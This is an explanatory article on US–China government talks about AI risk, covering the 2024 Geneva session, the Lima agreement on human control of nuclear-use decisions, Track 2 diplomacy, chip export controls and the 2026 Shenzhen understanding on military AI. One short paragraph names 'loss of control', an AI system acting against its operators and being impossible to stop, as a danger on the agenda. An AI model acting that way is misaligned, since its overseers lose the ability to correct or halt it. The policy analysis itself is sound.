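# US–China government talks on AI safety

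## What are the US–China government talks on AI, and what counts as a result?

The US–China talks on AI are occasional meetings in which the two governments discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. They began after a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, lapsed after the end of 2024 and resumed in 2026. They have no treaty behind them and no fixed schedule. The presidents agree at a summit that their officials should talk, but talks do not always follow. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, announced a line of communication for serious AI incidents and given their dialogue two names, but they had not agreed on any limit to what either country may build.

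Two American presidents have discussed AI with Xi Jinping. At Woodside, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the Biden White House. A year later, in Lima, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump returned to the subject with Xi in 2026. Their meeting in Shenzhen was their third that year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a fourth was due in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

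| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi agree that government experts should meet on AI risk |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first session on AI risk and safety |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agree on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree, by the Chinese account, to open a government dialogue on AI |
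| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Senior officials prepare, and the two presidents approve, an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree, by an American account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

### Who talks to whom

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. At the Geneva talks, American diplomats and technology officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met counterparts from five Chinese ministries and agencies and from the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

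In 2026, trade negotiators took over the AI talks. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns there. The Chinese state news agency, in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchange as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues". One reason for the change, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, is that the trade teams had the steadiest line of communication after many rounds of talks. The analysis also predicted, before either side had settled its team, that the AI dialogue would lean toward trade questions, including export controls. The risk is that when the same officials handle tariffs,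 chips and AI safety, either side can make progress on one subject depend on concessions on another, which negotiators call linkage.

Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of scholars, former officials and scientists from both countries, held alongside the official talks (Track 1). They are usually called Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend. Think tanks and universities run most of them. Participants can't bind their governments, so they can speak more freely. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* gives an example of Track 2 meetings contributing to official talks. China broke off direct military talks with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says the US side used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas about how to resume the talks, at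 what level and on what topics, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the military dialogue.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, goes further and says that years of quiet Track 2 discussion made the Lima agreement possible. He took part in such discussions, so he is well placed to know but also has some reason to think well of them. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own Track 2 meetings, makes a more modest claim. He told the same reporters that these discussions can gain time and prepare the ground, but do not make up for a lack of leadership.

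### What outsiders learn, and from whom

Official sessions take place in private, and most of what the public knows about them comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately. Neither government signs the other's readout, and each can leave out anything it finds inconvenient or uninteresting.

The Chinese and American accounts of the May 2026 Beijing summit differed on AI. A few days after Trump's visit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI. Anyone who followed only the American documents in May would therefore have missed the restart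 of the talks. The omission was not a denial, since the White House announced an AI dialogue in September.

The American side gave the fuller account of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it contains nothing about military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

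The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. But a television remark is weaker evidence than a readout, which is weaker than a text both governments have approved. The two governments can produce such a text when they want to. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and the Russian leader, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint written declaration that addressed nuclear war.

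### The dangers on the agenda

The two governments have between them named four kinds of danger.

One is misuse by non-state actors, such as a criminal gang or terrorist group using a capable AI model to help build a biological weapon. Both governments clearly want to prevent this. They have less common ground on misuse by states. At Geneva, the American delegation complained of misuse of AI "including by the PRC", meaning the Chinese government.

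Cyberattacks are the second danger. AI can help a lone hacker or an army unit break into computer systems, and Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in this way. As with the first danger, the two governments are therefore discussing partly a threat they share and partly the threat they pose to each other.

Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. People worry mainly about frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability. Xi's phrase about AI remaining under human control covers this danger, but it also covers much else.

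The last is the use of AI in military and nuclear decisions. AI can be dangerous here even if it doesn't launch weapons by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. The same concern applies to any military that wants to act quickly.

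The two governments rank these dangers differently. According to KPBS, American officials are concerned with cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Chinese officials are concerned with regime stability and self-reliance in making hardware. A Chinese official may therefore consider chips a relevant topic for a meeting on AI safety.

### Export controls

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and remote computing power. Frontier models need very large numbers of these chips, so the controls slow Chinese AI in general, both civilian and military. The United States imposed the first broad set in October 2022. As of November 2026, the most capable chip China could buy, under licence, was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the American company's second tier. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in data centres abroad. The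 Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access as well. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China has its own controls to bargain with. On 24 November its commerce ministry extended a pause on curbs affecting gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment, but kept open the option of retaliating later.

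### A scale of results

People who disagree about whether the talks have succeeded often have different results in mind. A six-step scale helps distinguish these results. Each step requires more of the two governments than the one before, and each has a precedent in nuclear diplomacy.

1. **A meeting held.** Officials of both governments discuss the subject, and both governments confirm it. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva on the prevention of surprise attack and went home without an agreement.
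2. **A shared vocabulary.** Both sides mean the same thing by the words that matter. The five recognised nuclear powers published a common glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work.
3. **A working channel.** Named people on each side can reach each other, know when they should, and do. The model is the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963.
4. **A declared principle.** Leaders state a rule in general terms. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did so in 1985 with the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which the three leaders in Shenzhen reaffirmed, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.
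5. **A defined commitment.** A text says what each side must do or refrain from doing, precisely enough for both to recognise a breach. The test ban treaty of 1963 named the places where its parties could not explode a nuclear device: the atmosphere, outer space and under water.
6. **A verified limit.** Each side can also check that the other complies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

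The order reflects how much each result binds a government and how much anyone can check, not how soon it will happen. Biden and Xi declared a principle in Lima almost two years before the two governments announced an AI incident channel, and one step does not guarantee the next.

The scale has to be applied carefully, because an announcement can look like a result one or two steps above what the governments have actually done. For example, the White House said in September that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US accordingly calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but China calls them the China–US AI dialogue, and Xinhua's English readout from Shenzhen two months later still used "artificial intelligence". A common name for the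 technology will not help the two governments much if they differ over what counts as an "incident", or over how much a person must do before a decision is under "human control".

The incident channel, which the two governments agreed in September to set up for communicating about serious AI incidents, raises a similar problem. Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Until those questions are settled and someone answers at the other end, the channel is an intention to reach the third step. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is at most a declared principle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how it will work. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details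 of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A promise to write rules later is not yet a commitment in the sense of the fifth step.

Even the lowest step can be hard to confirm from outside. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen that month, but by early December neither government had published a readout of a separate dialogue session.

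A session can fail on the upper steps of the scale and still succeed on the lower ones, mostly because the two ends require different things. A verified limit is arms control in the full sense, meaning agreed limits on weapons or military activities, usually with some means of checking them. The parties must agree on what to count, accept less of it than they might otherwise have, and let a rival look closely enough to be sure. This checking, called verification, can expose secrets that a government would rather keep. Any one of these demands can make a negotiation fail.

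A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capability. Two governments that intend to keep competing can both want one, because neither gains from an accidental war. Bessent made a similar point when he said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. A session that produces a hotline but no limits on capability may therefore still have been useful.

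Governments can easily abandon results that took little effort to reach. The military talks that stopped in 2022 were also a channel, and they ended over one visit to Taiwan. A principle that nobody has defined can last for years because nobody can tell when a government has broken it. So results on the lower steps deserve credit for the particular risk they reduce, and only while they are in use.

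The participants' aims also matter. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the new dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct line for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these aims would limit what either country may build.

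## What happened at the first session, in Geneva in May 2024?

On 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a closed session on the risks of AI. They signed nothing, and the American side had said beforehand that it didn't want a joint statement. Each government called the discussion constructive. Two years later, former American officials described the session as a failure and mostly blamed the Chinese delegation.

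### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi made a brief commitment on AI at Woodside. According to the American readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result. It noted that nobody had explained the form or scope of the talks, and it found the Chinese statement even vaguer.

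Even so, some on the American side had reason for optimism. Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about wanting a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

US officials publicly promised very little before the session. They briefed reporters anonymously, and Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) quotes one official as saying that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables" and that the US was not seeking a joint statement. The official also ruled out technical collaboration with China, including on frontier research, and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include export controls.

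The session would be an exchange of views, with each side explaining which risks it saw in advanced AI, how it dealt with them at home and what part it thought international governance should play. Han (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that the two sides would also discuss how they defined "risk" and "safety". The officials would not say whether AI in nuclear command would come up, and they said election interference was not specifically on the agenda.

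There is less evidence of what China expected. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, says that both countries had low expectations. A month after the session, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese representatives had tried to reverse the tightening of American technology controls and proposed joint AI research projects. The article gives no source for this. If it is right, China asked for the two things that American officials had ruled out before the meeting.

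### The delegations

Each government published a list of the agencies it sent, and the two lists agree.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
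| Agencies | White House, including the NSC; State Department; Commerce Department | Foreign ministry; science and technology ministry; industry and information technology ministry; National Development and Reform Commission (a powerful economic agency); Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator); the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

No minister led either side, though news agencies described the envoys as "high-level". Breaking Defense called the American leaders mid-tier and said Center did not hold ambassadorial rank. Yang ran one department of a ministry, so the leaders were probably close in seniority. Neither side's list of participants includes a defence ministry.

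Yang's department handles relations with the United States. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that month that the same ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. Its author concluded that China saw the session primarily as US–China diplomacy and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate in August 2024 that the US government has broad powers over AI in national security but leaves most other AI governance to sector regulators. In Lucero's account, it therefore chose national security officials to lead its delegation and discuss risks it could directly manage. The Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, also attended.

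### The two readouts

Both governments published their summaries on 15 May. The American one came from Adrienne Watson, the NSC spokesperson. The Chinese one appeared on the social media account of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs published the Chinese text with an English translation.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
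| Risk | The two sides exchanged perspectives on AI safety and risk management | The two sides presented their views of the risks and their measures to govern them |
| Benefits | AI can help sustainable development in rich and poor countries | AI can support economic and social development |
| International rules | Build a global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Give the United Nations the leading role in a widely accepted framework |
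| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open to help manage competition | Carry out what the two presidents agreed at Woodside |

In their readouts, both governments said that AI has benefits and risks and that they should stay in touch, but the two accounts otherwise had little in common. Each government reported its own complaint and omitted the other's.

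Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant. They described China's surveillance of its citizens through street cameras and chat apps, which may have been part of what she meant. Geopolitechs also guessed that she was referring to surveillance, along with disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the US had to raise such points for its domestic audience in an election year.

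The Chinese complaint was probably aimed at the chip controls, Biden's August 2023 order to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and possible controls on the most advanced AI models. Reuters had reported earlier in May that his administration was considering such model controls, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The newspaper's translation of the readout has "restrictions and suppression", which is harsher than "restrictions and pressure" and closer to the Chinese wording.

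The two governments also disagreed, less openly, about who should write international rules. China wanted the work done mainly through the UN. The US spoke of "global consensus" and did not say whether it would accept the UN as the main forum. Keaten and Chan observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the US.

Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Officials may well have discussed all four, but they published nothing showing that the two sides agreed about any specific danger.

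### Later accounts of what went wrong

Center gave the most direct account of any named participant. WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) transcribes a radio interview he gave before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. He said that the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously and that the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He called his counterparts professional and courteous, but said they chose not to take AI risk seriously.

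The harshest account is in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the talks told the magazine that China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

The Los Angeles Times spoke to four people who attended, whom it also did not name. They said the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. This is a milder claim, because it means the Chinese did discuss the risk, if only briefly.

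The milder version fits the readouts better. Both governments reported on 15 May that they had exchanged views on AI risk, and the American government had no obvious reason to credit China with a discussion that never took place. This isn't conclusive, because diplomatic summaries tend to make meetings sound better than they were. It is still reasonable to treat China's alleged flat refusal to discuss safety as an unconfirmed claim from unnamed sources. China's own readout confirms that it objected to the controls.

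Several former American officials have criticized China's choice of delegates. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's NSC, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the US sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Melanie Hart, formerly of the State Department, told reporters that Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical knowledge of AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Rush Doshi, another former Biden official, said that China's choice of its foreign ministry over a technical agency limited what the talks could achieve, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

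An article in The Decoder says Doshi led the negotiations, but both governments named Chhabra and Center as the American leaders at Geneva. Doshi may have led a different part of the diplomacy, or the article may be wrong.

His point about the foreign ministry also needs some qualification. Yang led the Chinese side, but the White House confirmed that the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator sent people too. The American complaint could still be fair, because those agencies may have sent officials with little technical knowledge, or Yang may have done most of the talking. The published lists name only the leaders, so outsiders can't check.

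Claims about Chinese motives are weaker evidence than claims about what happened in the room. Hart thinks Beijing used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also offered a less hostile explanation, that China's leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. If that is right, the Chinese delegation may have been sincere when it called the American concerns theoretical.

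These witnesses have positions to defend. Center and Sullivan were explaining the results of their own diplomacy, and McGuire uses Geneva to argue for much tighter export controls. The claim that the Americans arrived with high hopes also fits poorly with their briefing before the session, when they said they expected no deliverables. They may have lowered expectations in public while privately hoping for more.

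Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes the session more neutrally, saying that the two sides expected to have different conversations. Like the former officials, he says that the US brought technical experts and that the Chinese team wanted the export controls lifted.

No named Chinese participant appears in any of these accounts. The Chinese side comes from the readout and from commentators. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times, a state newspaper, the day after the session that China had behaved responsibly and had pointed out inappropriate American actions because it wanted AI to benefit everyone. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences blamed American hardliners. Neither man claimed to have attended the session.

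The Geopolitechs analysis is more useful because its author had attended several expert discussions on AI governance in China and abroad. Most of the Chinese experts there cared most about China's right to develop AI and how far American controls would go. Some thought China had already overtaken the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and submit to safety evaluations, while the US Congress had passed no comparable law and the White House relied heavily on voluntary promises. Someone who believed China was ahead would not have thought it needed American advice on safety, and could have considered chips the most important subject at the talks.

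### What the session achieved

The Geneva session reached the first step on the six-step scale of results, because the two governments met on the subject and both confirmed that they had. They may have compared definitions of "risk" and "safety", but they did not publish a shared vocabulary, which would have been the second step. The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication in its readout, but the readout did not set one up.

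US officials had asked beforehand only for an exchange of views, and by that standard the session was a success. Center has since described a somewhat higher aim, to frame an agenda for the dialogue, but the session did not produce one. Geopolitechs called the session "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but thought it a success that the two countries could discuss AI calmly at all when relations were so tense. RSIS valued the session as a precedent and suggested that later talks focus on human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima that November.

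A second round seemed likely at first. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington wanted to continue. According to China-US Focus, one possible subject was how each country was trying to align frontier systems with human values.

No second round took place in the eight months Biden had left in office, and neither government has publicly explained why. A week after the Geneva session, RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested. As of May 2026, Geneva was "still the only one so far", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

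## How did the two sides come to agree on human control of weapons?

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Bessent says Trump and Xi extended the idea to military decisions in general in Shenzhen two years later, but neither government has put that in writing.

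### The wording

Biden and Xi signed no joint document in Lima. Each government put the sentence on human control in its own readout, and the English texts match almost word for word. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, while the American readout says they "affirmed" it, but this makes no practical difference.

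The American readout also has a broader sentence on military AI, in which the leaders call for careful thought about the risks and for developing the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout includes only the sentence on nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account from its spokesperson dated a few hours later, includes the broader sentence, so China accepted both.

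Even the sentence on nuclear weapons comes near the end of that readout, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests may reflect Chinese reluctance. In the Chinese-language text, which 韩 and 杨 reported for Xinhua, the commitment is only the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance. This placement is weak evidence of reluctance, because the readout may have covered AI last for other reasons, and the ministry repeated the commitment the same day.

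The sentence doesn't mention AI, and it concerns AI only because both governments placed it among their remarks on AI. Read alone, it would also rule out much simpler automatic systems, such as one that launched missiles whenever a sensor detected a nuclear explosion.

### What the Lima sentence leaves open

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a chain of events. Sensors detect what may be an attack, and analysts or software judge whether it is real. Advisers prepare options and the leader chooses one. Officers then transmit the order and crews carry it out. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, which it reserves for a human.

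Early warning is the most obvious gap. An AI system reading radar and satellite data could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a leader with only minutes to respond might order a nuclear strike. A human would have made the decision, so both governments could say they had kept to the Lima sentence.

Decision support raises a similar problem. Software could rank the available responses, predict how the enemy would react to each and recommend one. The leader could reject the recommendation, but might not have the time or information to do so.

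The sentence is less clear about targeting. A leader might decide to use nuclear weapons but leave software to choose the targets. "The decision to use" a weapon could include the choice of target or mean only the decision to fire.

Delegation in a crisis is a harder case. A leader could authorise a commander in advance to launch if communications failed, which fits the sentence because the commander is human. But if the leader instead ordered a machine to launch under certain conditions, a person would have made the decision perhaps weeks earlier, without knowing what was happening at the time of launch. That might not count as human control, and neither government has said whether it would.

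The Lima texts also contain nothing about verification. Each government would have to trust the other's account of how its nuclear command works, and few subjects are more secret. An American inspector watching a Chinese launch exercise would see people at their desks but couldn't tell how much of the work the software did.

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own than the one Biden and Xi agreed to. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would include at least some early warning and decision support.

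In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan defended the sentence as a beginning, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he described a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

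This is a reasonable defence, but if neither government planned to automate the decision, neither gave anything up in Lima. The promise would matter more later, if faster weapons gave one of them a reason to break it. Sullivan also said he had no assurance that Trump's incoming team would carry the agreement forward.

### How China came to accept it

China had resisted for some time. American and Chinese officials briefly resumed nuclear arms talks in November 2023, but these soon stalled, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Washington then pressed Beijing for months to discuss nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match the 2022 American commitment, as RSIS noted at the time. The Geneva session that month is not thought to have covered nuclear decisions.

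Governments met in Seoul in September 2024 to discuss military AI, and China declined to sign the resulting document. In Lima, a reporter described the document to Sullivan as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches and asked whether China's position had changed since. Sullivan said only China could explain its decisions. When pressed, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

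China may not have changed its mind about the principle between refusing in Seoul and agreeing in Lima. In Seoul, it may have objected to the forum or to something else in the document.

The Lima sentence may also have been easier for China to accept because it didn't involve warhead numbers. The US Defense Department estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads, compared with the 1,770 that the United States had deployed. With a smaller arsenal that it has said little about, China has good reason to avoid talks about numbers. Sullivan distinguished the sentence from arms control and called it "nuclear risk reduction", meaning practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation.

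GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported resistance. Biden did get China to make a statement it had not made with the United States before. But China had also been pressed to hold talks on nuclear arms, and the agreement did not automatically lead to them. Sullivan said he was not predicting any further steps.

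### Did Track 2 make the agreement possible?

Shanahan, the retired general, told KPBS that the Lima agreement "was only possible" because of years of Track 2 discussion. This could mean that the meetings helped, or that there would have been no agreement without them. There is some evidence that they helped, but very little that they were necessary.

The timing supports him to some extent. Reuters reported that American and Chinese experts had resumed semi-official exchanges on nuclear arms while the official talks were stalled. If the Geneva talks didn't cover nuclear decisions either, somebody had to prepare the subject elsewhere, and people like Shanahan had been discussing it for years.

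But the same report says that in those exchanges, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policies hadn't changed, and called Western assessments "exaggerations". They were discussing the size and purpose of China's arsenal, not AI, but their remarks show that participants in unofficial meetings can repeat official positions.

The agreement also has a simpler explanation. American officials had made a public commitment themselves and spent months asking China to match it. Then a summit approached at which both presidents wanted something to announce. A short principle that required neither side to give up much would have suited that occasion, whether or not scholars had discussed it first.

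To show that Track 2 was necessary, Shanahan would need something like an unofficial draft that contained the Lima wording before officials used it, or a Chinese official who said that the meetings had changed minds in Beijing. He offered neither in his remarks to KPBS. The discussions plausibly helped by making the idea familiar in both capitals and so easier to accept, but that is much less than making the agreement possible.

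### How an unofficial idea reaches a government

Beran's account of the military talks that China broke off in 2022 is better evidence of how Track 2 can influence governments, because she was in the White House at the time and can describe what officials did with the ideas.

China had closed the channel normally used to arrange new military talks. A formal proposal was also risky, because a formal refusal would have made it harder for either side to raise the subject again. Track 2 meetings let the Americans try out their ideas before proposing them formally.

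Chinese participants could respond without committing anyone, then go home and tell officials what they had heard, while the Americans did the same in Washington. Beran doesn't describe this stage, but the method depends on ideas reaching people in government.

The two sides could make commitments only in the formal negotiations that followed. In the year after Woodside, the two militaries resumed high-level contacts, policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and contacts between regional commanders, all of which the White House listed in its Lima readout.

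In this example, unofficial discussion helped arrange talks that both governments turned out to want. It didn't persuade either government to give up a weapon or accept an inspection. American and Soviet scientists had tried something more ambitious at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

Ideas can also pass from governments to unofficial meetings. Beran is the incoming president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit that has organised exchanges since 1972. Before the September 2026 summit, she said the committee was looking for ways to use whatever the two presidents said about AI as a starting point for its next Track 2 meeting. Even a vague statement by Xi could help, because it would probably make Chinese participants more comfortable discussing AI.

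Several groups now hold Track 2 meetings on AI. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She called them "very substantive" and sensed that both sides felt vulnerable. Shanahan says that Chinese participants see their country as the underdog in AI and now admit that it lags in some areas, but say that the subject is too important not to discuss.

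### The limits of Track 2

Nobody at a Track 2 meeting can commit a government, so even a promising conversation may lead to nothing. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the meetings need some government support on both sides to work. He finds them useful as a "road map" to each side's views and likely reactions. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in them than earlier administrations did. If so, American officials may miss useful ideas that come up there.

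The experts who took part may also have understood the shared danger better than the people who make policy in their governments. Sacks heard much common ground in her meetings. But in the weeks before the September summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying leading American models through "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another) and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook".

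People who spend years in unofficial talks are likely to be more interested in cooperation than colleagues who stay away. American listeners often can't know whether a Chinese participant's remark is a personal opinion, an official position or a test of the American reaction. Chinese listeners have a similar problem with former American officials who hope to return to government.

The public evidence on Track 2 is also one-sided. Beran, Shanahan, Sacks and Kennedy are all Americans who have taken part in such meetings or run them. A Chinese participant might give a different account of which side changed its views.

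### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In his CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, Bessent described the agreement on military AI ("SI", in his words) in three ways, as The Straits Times reports:

- humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

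These are different promises. The first covers every military decision that an AI system makes, the second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the launch of a major operation and leaves open what happens afterwards. Bessent may have meant the same thing each time, but negotiators would have to choose one for a written agreement.

Trump's remarks suggest that he and Xi didn't settle such details. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that both leaders thought at least some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's (2026) report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He was talking about AI in general, but if the presidents left those limits undefined, they probably didn't work out what it means for a human to be "involved" in a military decision.

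The Chinese readout has only Xi's general phrase about AI remaining under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that he had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, when discussing AI development as a whole. The phrase is therefore not good evidence that China confirmed a new military commitment in Shenzhen.

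Bessent may have heard Xi's usual phrase and taken it to cover military operations, which it plausibly does. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened because there is no written text of the wider pledge.

The Lima agreement was stronger in this respect because officials had negotiated the sentence before the presidents met, and both governments published it within a day. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of military activity, but American officials would have no Chinese text to cite if they wanted to hold China to it.

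The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive, strategically stable relationship", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The plan could include a clause on military AI, but neither government has said publicly that it will add one.

### What does it mean for a human to be involved?

Suppose an army wants to destroy 200 enemy air-defence vehicles over two days. It has drones that can find and identify such vehicles without help.

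One officer studies the plan for an hour, then approves the area, the type of target and the two-day limit. The drones leave, then choose and strike all 200 vehicles without further approval from her.

Another officer has the same drones but must approve each strike. When the software finds a vehicle, it shows him an image and a recommendation, and no drone strikes until he agrees. He makes 200 decisions, whereas the officer who approved the plan made one.

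Both armies could say that a human was involved. Whether they would be keeping the Shenzhen understanding depends on which version of it applies.

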